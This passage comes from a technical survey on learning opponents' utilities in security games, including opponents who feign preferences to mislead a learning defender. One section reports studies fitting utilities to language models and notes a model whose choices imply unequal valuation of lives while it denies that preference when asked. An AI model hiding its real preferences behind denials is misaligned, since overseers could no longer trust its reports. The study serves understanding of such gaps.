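where δ and γ are estimated from the choices, and γ here is not a discount factor. With one pair of estimates, δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, a coverage of 25 percent counts as 14 percent and a coverage of 75 percent as 97 percent. The weight on perceived coverage was negative, as expected. The curve is the opposite of the one in prospect theory, a well-known theory of decisions under risk, in which people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. A defender who had simply adopted the textbook bias would therefore have made the wrong correction.

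The second problem was that participants reacted to their own results. After a successful attack, they chose a similar cell in the next round 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 52.45 percent after a failure. Some of this difference may arise because attacks succeed more often in lightly patrolled cells, and someone who prefers such cells may return to them regardless of the result.

Their model, SHARP, adjusts the utilities after each round as follows:

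1. For each type of cell, defined by its coverage, animals, penalty and distance, subtract the number of failed attacks from the number of successful ones and divide by the total.
2. Average this score over all rounds so far. For a type that participants have not yet faced, estimate each round's score from the five most similar types that they have.
3. If the score is positive, give more weight to the animals and less to coverage and distance. Do the reverse if it is negative.
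4. Make only a quarter of the full adjustment after the first round, then a third, a half and finally all of it, because early data cover few types of cell.

In one example, a perfect record of success raises a cell's utility from about −0.3 to about 0.8, which triples the odds of an attack there relative to a cell whose utility stays the same.

The comparison started with a maximin defence, which maximises the defender's worst-case payoff and needs no data. In the second round, every learned model except SHARP did significantly worse than maximin. In one layout, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 for SUQR with the perceived-coverage curve, −0.18 for maximin and −0.10 for SHARP. SUQR with the curve took all five rounds to make up its early losses in one layout, and two more elaborate versions of SUQR never did. SHARP outperformed the other learned models in every round after the first.

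The early failures came mainly from the narrow range of coverages participants had faced, not from too few choices. The models had to extrapolate, and the defences they recommended took them further outside that range. For a ranger service, where a round may last months, starting with a cautious defence and gradually trusting the model more could save many animals. But SHARP's second-round advantage over maximin was small, so most of the benefit in that round came from avoiding a bad defence.

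### Which errors in the model are harmless?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes statistical misspecification, where the chosen functions cannot represent the opponent's behaviour, from behavioural misspecification, where the opponent does not follow the assumed decision rule. In the second case, the method may fit the behaviour perfectly and still return a reward function that is not the opponent's.

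Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed choice model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. An error meets their weaker standard of harmlessness if the estimated reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stronger standard if it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
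|---|---|---|
| Quantal response to the optimal value of each action | if the opponent uses every action and picks the best ones most often | if only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | if only the randomness weight is wrong, and in some other cases | if only the randomness weight is wrong |
| Best response | no error is harmless | no guarantee even without an error |

Assuming quantal response is therefore much safer than assuming best response, but the weaker standard may not be enough for a defender. Suppose a poacher makes 50 percent of his attacks at his best target, 30 percent at the second best and 20 percent at the worst, however much the targets differ in value to him. Rangers who assume quantal response will correctly identify his best target under every recorded coverage. But if the targets ranked in the same order under all of those coverages, his attack shares never changed,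 so the rangers will wrongly conclude that he ignores patrols.

When an opponent acts over many steps, a wrong discount factor can cause larger errors in the inferred preferences than a wrong β. Suppose two intruders have a discount factor of 0.89 and differ only in that the second gets 89 more for breaking into the file server and 100 less at the next step, whatever he does there. Both behave the same way, since 89 − 0.89·100 = 0. A defender who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would calculate a difference of 89 − 0.9·100 = −1 between the two intruders' values for the break-in. The defender can't tell the intruders apart by their behaviour, so no single estimate can be right about both. Making both reward differences ten times as large would also make the error ten times as large.

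A defender's wrong belief about the environment has a similar effect. An exploit that works half the time has an expected value of 0 both for an intruder who gains 3 from success and loses 3 from failure and for one with the opposite preferences. A defender who believes it works 60 percent of the time would calculate its value as 0.6 for the first intruder and −0.6 for the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means the two are unrelated. With any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however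 small, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

They also show that no continuous choice model can guarantee a good estimate of preferences when the observed behaviour deviates slightly from the model. If a poacher's preferences are extremely weak, he chooses almost at random, and a tiny change in his attack shares is enough to reverse the estimated preferences. This hardly affects predictions of his next attack, because either estimate gives all targets nearly equal probabilities.

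These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. Prior knowledge can exclude some of the worst pairs. If all the intruders' rewards must lie between −10 and 10, their rewards at the second step can differ by at most 20, and the error in the value of the break-in is at most 0.01·20 = 0.2. That error is small if the files are worth 10, but large if the intruder has little at stake.

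*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion under stronger assumptions. If a reward function close to the true one explains the opponent's behaviour under the assumed model, the estimate transfers to new environments about as well as the opponent's own behaviour does, apart from sampling error. This result covers an opponent who is slightly mistaken about its goal, but not one who never errs, because the method needs some randomness in the opponent's choices to identify the reward.

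### Play that is only approximately an equilibrium

In games where several players respond to each other, an estimate can be wrong because the players are close to an equilibrium but not at one. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) propose a measure of fit for this case in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*. For candidate weights θ, they calculate how much each player could have gained by changing only its own action, add up these gains over the players, and average the totals over the observations. The estimate is the θ with the smallest average.

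The older method instead uses the slope of each player's utility at the observed action. It treats this slope as constant over all the actions the player could have taken, so it can greatly exaggerate how much utility a small mistake loses. Suppose a firm can produce any amount x from 0 to 10 and earns 5x − x²/2. Its best output is 5, but it produces 6, which costs it 0.5. The slope at 6 is −1, so the older method calculates a gain of 6 from cutting output to zero. If the firm produces 5.1, the true cost is 0.005, but the older method gives 0.51. As mistakes get smaller, the new loss becomes negligible much faster than the older method's estimate.

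Feik and colleagues prove that the new loss is never larger than the old one. If the utilities are linear in θ, the new loss is convex and therefore easy to minimise. Evaluating it requires only each player's best response, which is usually much easier to compute than an equilibrium. Under additional conditions on the curvature of the utilities, a small loss implies that the observed actions are close to a predicted equilibrium. In simulations with 20 firms selling in seven markets, the new method remained accurate with noisy observations, while the older one produced degenerate estimates.

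This improvement does not extend to the basic security game. When an attacker divides its attacks among targets and the coverage is fixed, its expected utility is linear in the attack probabilities, so the slope is constant. Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are equal in such cases. The new method is more useful against an opponent who chooses a quantity with diminishing returns, such as how much to spend on each of several attacks.

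### Language models as a test case

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, reverse the order of the options and change the wording, so they can test assumptions that rangers cannot check. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property.

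They fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles quantal response but uses normally distributed noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model prefers x to y with probability

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Coin-flip choices would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples.

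The fitted utilities also predicted some answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Linear functions of a large model's internal activations predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Rangers cannot get this kind of evidence about a poacher, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to it, because the researchers trained these functions on the same choices.

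The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems. Most triples from a list of 500 very different outcomes contain no close comparisons, so even an erratic chooser would produce few cycles if its utilities were widely spread.

Averaging over the order of the options can also hide unstable choices. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and combine the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. If a model picks an outcome 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 45 percent when it comes second, the combined figure is 70 percent, which is 25 percentage points away from the rate in either order. However, larger models were more decisive after this averaging, so a habit of picking the first option cannot explain their choices.

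Some of the most striking results also depend on fitting a curve to the inferred utilities. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices imply trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculate such rates by fitting a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N lives in each country. If a is the same for both countries, a difference of 2.3·a in b produces a tenfold exchange rate, so when a is small, a slight effect of wording can change the rate greatly. They also note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. A defender would need to know whether the model's choices or its denial predicts what it does.

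Other studies vary the form of the question. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) examines whether value preferences hold across responses of different lengths. It asks models to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, ordered by their own priorities, and infers their preferences from how early each of 301 values appears. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) probes preferences by varying parameters. Such tests can reveal contradictions that random triples would miss. For example, a model that prefers $1,000 now to $2,000 in a year should not switch to the later payment when it falls to $1,900.

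Before relying on a fitted utility to predict an AI agent, a defender can run similar checks. The defender can estimate the utility using one order and one set of wordings, then measure the prediction error on the reverse order, on new wordings and on tasks where the agent has to act. If the error is much larger in these tests than on repeated questions in the original form, the fitted utility partly reflects how the questions were asked.

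## What if the opponent chooses in order to mislead the defender?

An opponent who knows that the defender is estimating its preferences may make worse choices now to face a weaker defence later. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two targets and one guard. The attacker values A three times as much as B, and the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

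| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Against an attacker who always picks his best target, the defender should guard A three quarters of the time, which makes the attacker indifferent between the targets. If he breaks the tie in the defender's favour, as such models usually assume, he attacks A and gains 0.75 on average.

Now suppose the opponent behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the opponent likes both targets equally, and so guards each half the time. The opponent then attacks A and gains 1.5, while the defender's expected loss doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

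More observations would not reveal the mistake. Coverage is split between A and B, and the attacker prefers A until its share reaches 0.75, but he acts as if he switches to B at 0.5. A binary search for the boundary therefore converges to 0.5, and ten more queries make the estimate about a thousand times more precise without bringing it closer to 0.75.

### What the opponent can gain

Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that an attacker's best deception in a security game is to make the defender choose its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. The defender can find this strategy without any data about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning. If the maximin strategy gives every target some coverage but none full coverage, one optimal deception is to act as if the game were zero-sum. This deception is believable because defenders often expect an opponent to want the opposite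 of what they want.

In the park, the maximin coverage is 1/3 everywhere if the rangers count all successful attacks as equally bad. The poacher would then attack B, which is worth 1 to him at that coverage, compared with 0.2 under the best defence against his true preferences. The share of successful attacks would rise from 40 to 67 percent.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows the same limit in general Stackelberg games. By acting on false payoffs, the opponent can bring about any outcome that gives the defender at least its maximin payoff, and no other. An efficient algorithm can find suitable false payoffs.

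The opponent can gain a great deal by misleading the defender. In a game based on one of their examples, the opponent has a safe option worth 0.1 and a risky one worth 1 if the defender plays its second action and 0 if it plays its first. The defender gets 1 if it plays its first action and the opponent takes the risk, and 0 otherwise. The defender should play its first action 90 percent of the time, which gives it 0.9 and the opponent 0.1. If the opponent acts as if the safe option were worth 0.99, the defender plays its first action only 1 percent of the time. The opponent then gets 0.99 and the defender 0.01.

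These results rest on several assumptions:

- The opponent knows the defender's payoffs and how the defender will use its estimate. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) studies opponents who must first learn those payoffs from the defender's reactions.
- The false choices made while the defender is learning cost the opponent nothing that matters in the long run.
- The opponent keeps acting on the false utility after the defender has settled on a strategy.
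- The defender is prepared to believe any payoffs.

A defender can weaken the last assumption with outside evidence. If market prices show that A is worth at least twice as much as B, the attacker in the first example can't credibly pretend they are equal. If he acts as if A were worth exactly 2, the defender guards A two thirds of the time and the attacker gains 1. His advantage from deception therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

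*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) extends the problem to games with several moves. According to *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), an opponent who knows both sides' payoffs can also mislead a defender who learns only which of its own actions has the highest payoff. The opponent responds by a fixed rule, chosen so that the defender's best action against it benefits the opponent, and the defender correctly learns to take that action.

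Deception does not always hurt the defender. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player pretends to like mutual cooperation. The first player then commits to cooperating, and each loses 1 instead of 2. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives an example in which manipulation partly corrects a bias in the defender's estimation method.

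### Committing to a policy

A defender can reduce its losses by choosing a policy, which is a plan made in advance for how to respond to each utility it might infer. The policy works by making the opponent give up some of its own utility if it acts as though it had different preferences.

Gan, Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a poacher whose preferences depend on the price of wildlife products. Each period is equally likely to be type A or type B. In type A periods, a successful attack brings him 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. In type B periods, it brings him 1 in either area. He loses 1 if he meets a patrol. The rangers gain 1 for stopping an attack in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and they lose 1 for each attack they miss.

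The best defence against type A is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an expected payoff of 0. The rangers should divide their time equally against type B. A type A poacher therefore has a reason to imitate type B. If the rangers are misled and divide their time equally, he can attack area 1 and expect a payoff of ½·3 − ½·1 = 1.

The rangers can remove this incentive by patrolling area 2 very slightly less than area 1 whenever they infer type B. A real type B poacher then attacks area 2. An imitator has to attack it too, because attacking area 1 would reveal his type. His expected payoff from attacking area 2 is only ½·⅓ − ½·1 = −⅓, so he does better by acting on his true preferences. The rangers' average payoff is then about 0.25, compared with 0 if they ignore imitation or use the same coverage for both types.

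This solution works only if the rangers can respond when a poacher they believed was type B attacks area 1. If they couldn't change their patrols again, the poacher could imitate type B until they settled on a plan and then attack wherever he liked.

A policy must also account for every utility the opponent could plausibly display. In the first example, if an attacker seems to value both targets equally, the defender could similarly steer them towards B. But the attacker could then act as if A were worth 1.1 and still gain 1.43.

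Gan, Guo and colleagues solve this problem for security games with a finite list of possible attacker types. They judge a policy by its efficiency, the defender's payoff as a share of what it would have been against a truthful attacker, for the type where this share is lowest. Payoffs are first shifted so that none is negative. To test whether some policy reaches a given efficiency ξ, their algorithm works as follows:

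1. Calculate the defender's payoff against each type if that type were truthful, and sort the types from highest to lowest.
2. Go through the list and choose a coverage and a target for each type. The coverage must give the defender at least a share ξ of its truthful payoff, and no earlier type may gain by imitating this one.
3. If this fails for any type, no policy reaches ξ.

A binary search over ξ then finds the best policy under which no attacker gains by misrepresenting its preferences. The problem is much harder in general Stackelberg games. Gan, Xu and colleagues try to maximise the defender's average payoff over K possible attacker types. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/K of the best achievable payoff, assuming, as is standard, that P ≠ NP. The problem becomes tractable if the defender may randomise between several plans for each type and considers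 only policies that make truthfulness optimal for the attacker.

For attackers whose possible types are unknown, Gan, Guo and colleagues propose a simpler policy. The defender computes the usual best coverage, which often makes several targets equally attractive to the type it has inferred. It then steers the attacker towards one of these targets at random, with higher probabilities for targets where an attack hurts the defender less. Which target is chosen matters to the attacker only if he is imitating another type. In the first example, setting the parameter that controls this randomness to 10 reduces the most the attacker can earn by deception from 1.5 to 1.15, which is still more than the 0.75 he gets from being truthful.

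In tests of these policies on random security games, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation when all the possible attacker types were random. Adding a type with exactly opposite interests to the defender's made this loss much larger, because every attacker could then imitate that type. The optimal policy sometimes recovered almost the whole loss, and the simpler policy usually performed somewhere between the optimal policy and ignoring manipulation.

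### Planning against a set of possible utilities

If only some of the recorded choices are deceptive, the defender can calculate how far those choices could have shifted its estimate. Butler, Nguyen and Sinha, in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, study a group of attackers with known payoffs who follow quantal response with an unknown β. Another attacker is fully rational and uses its attacks to distort the defender's estimate of β. The defender cannot tell which attacker made which attack, just as defenders often cannot tell who set a snare.

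The maximum likelihood estimate of β is the value at which the predicted average utility of the attacks equals the observed average. The deceiver can raise this average most by always attacking the best target and lower it most by always attacking the worst. If it makes f attacks for each honest one, the learned β can therefore lie anywhere between the solutions of

(1 + f)·U(β_learned) = U(β_true) + f·U_best

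and the same equation with U_worst, where U(β) is the average utility of an attacker with that β. In the park at the coverage (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), suppose the true β is 1 and there is one deceptive snare for every ten honest ones. The deceiver can make the rangers learn any β from 0.48 to 1.18.

The rangers can also use these equations in reverse. If they learn a β of 1 and know that the deceptive share f is at most 0.1, the true β must lie between 0.82 and 1.82, whatever the deceiver is trying to achieve. Observing more snares would not narrow this range unless f fell.

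Butler and colleagues instead assume that the deceiver chooses the distortion that is best for it against a naive defender. They prove that the learned β never falls when the true β rises, so a binary search can find all the true values that would have led to the observed estimate. For short records, they repeat the search with different simulated random draws and use the smallest interval that contains all the results. The defender then chooses the coverage with the best payoff under the least favourable β in this interval, also allowing for the rational attacker's best response.

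This method raised the defender's payoff substantially and lowered the deceiver's in simulations with 50 honest attacks under each of five coverages, averaged over more than 200 games per setting. But the defender had to know everyone's payoffs and the share of deceptive attacks, and the deceiver did not anticipate the countermeasure. If it had, the narrower interval might have missed the true β, though the range from 0.82 to 1.82 would still have contained it.

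A defender can also plan using payoff intervals or probabilities from sources other than the opponent's choices. Gan, Guo and colleagues note that such defences are immune to misleading choices but weaker, because they do not use what the opponent's behaviour reveals.

### Delaying the response

A misleading choice lowers the opponent's payoff immediately and benefits him only later. In the first example, an attacker who attacks B when A has a coverage of 0.625 gives up 0.5. If the deception succeeds, he gains up to 0.75 in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these gains are worth up to 6.75 if they start in the next round, but only about 0.32 if they start 30 rounds later, which is less than the 0.5 he gave up. He might still choose falsely near the true boundary of 0.75, where he loses little, but such choices also mislead the defender less.

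In their work on far-sighted opponents, Haghtalab and colleagues turn this into a general method. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the defender uses each response only after D rounds, a false choice can bring a future benefit of at most γ^D/(1 − γ). Writing T_γ for 1/(1 − γ), a delay of

D = T_γ·ln(T_γ/ε)

rounds ensures that the opponent never gives up more than ε in any round. The defender therefore needs a learning method that tolerates responses within ε of the best one, even if the opponent picks the most misleading of them.

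CLINCH, the search described earlier for the best coverage, can tolerate such responses if it sets each lower limit slightly below the coverage it has just tested, and the number of queries stays of the same order. Between queries, the defender plays the best coverage it has found so far, so it does not have to leave targets badly protected while it waits.

The delays can be long. For an error of at most 0.1 in the coverages of the park, the theorem requires an ε of about 0.00004. The defender must then wait 125 rounds after each query if γ is 0.9, and 1,480 rounds if γ is 0.99. If a round is a day, 1,480 rounds is about four years.

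The discount factor can also represent the chance that the opponent will still be active in the next round. A poacher with a 10 percent risk of arrest per round has a γ of at most 0.9, so effective law enforcement also makes his choices more reliable evidence of his preferences. A rival state that expects to face the same defender for decades has a γ close to 1, so delay offers little protection against it.

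If the defender doesn't know γ, it can run several copies of the search with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Copies with too short a delay may produce false results, but the defender can rely on the coverages that the copies with longer delays agree on. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this works, though the total loss is somewhat larger.

### Which guarantees survive

The sample-complexity theorems assume that each choice depends only on the opponent's true utility, the current options and random error. A strategic opponent also considers how the defender will use the observation. If the opponent consistently acts on false weights, the d/N rate for linear utilities still holds, but the estimate converges to the false weights.

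The 8ε bound on the loss also holds as long as the opponent keeps up the displayed behaviour, so the chosen defence is nearly the best one against that behaviour. If the opponent returns to its true preferences once the defence is in place, the bound no longer applies. Tests such as Afriat's can expose an opponent whose choices fit no utility function, but not an opponent who consistently acts on a false utility function.

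For far-sighted opponents, the bound for CLINCH survives with an added cost. Over T rounds, the defender's total loss compared with the best defence is at most of the order of

n·(ln T + T_γ),

apart from logarithmic factors in the other quantities. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that methods based on models of random error, including quantal response, lack the robustness this argument needs. A far-sighted opponent's errors are deliberate, so they don't average out. In the related problem of setting prices for a returning buyer, earlier work proved that every method must lose at least on the order of ln ln T + T_γ, so some cost from the buyer's patience is unavoidable.

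*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that a defender can gain from learning in repeated games, even when the opponent is free to mislead it in any way. The pricing problem above had also led people to believe that nobody can learn effectively from a fully strategic opponent. The paper reaches its more hopeful conclusion by averaging over the opponent's possible types instead of considering the worst one.
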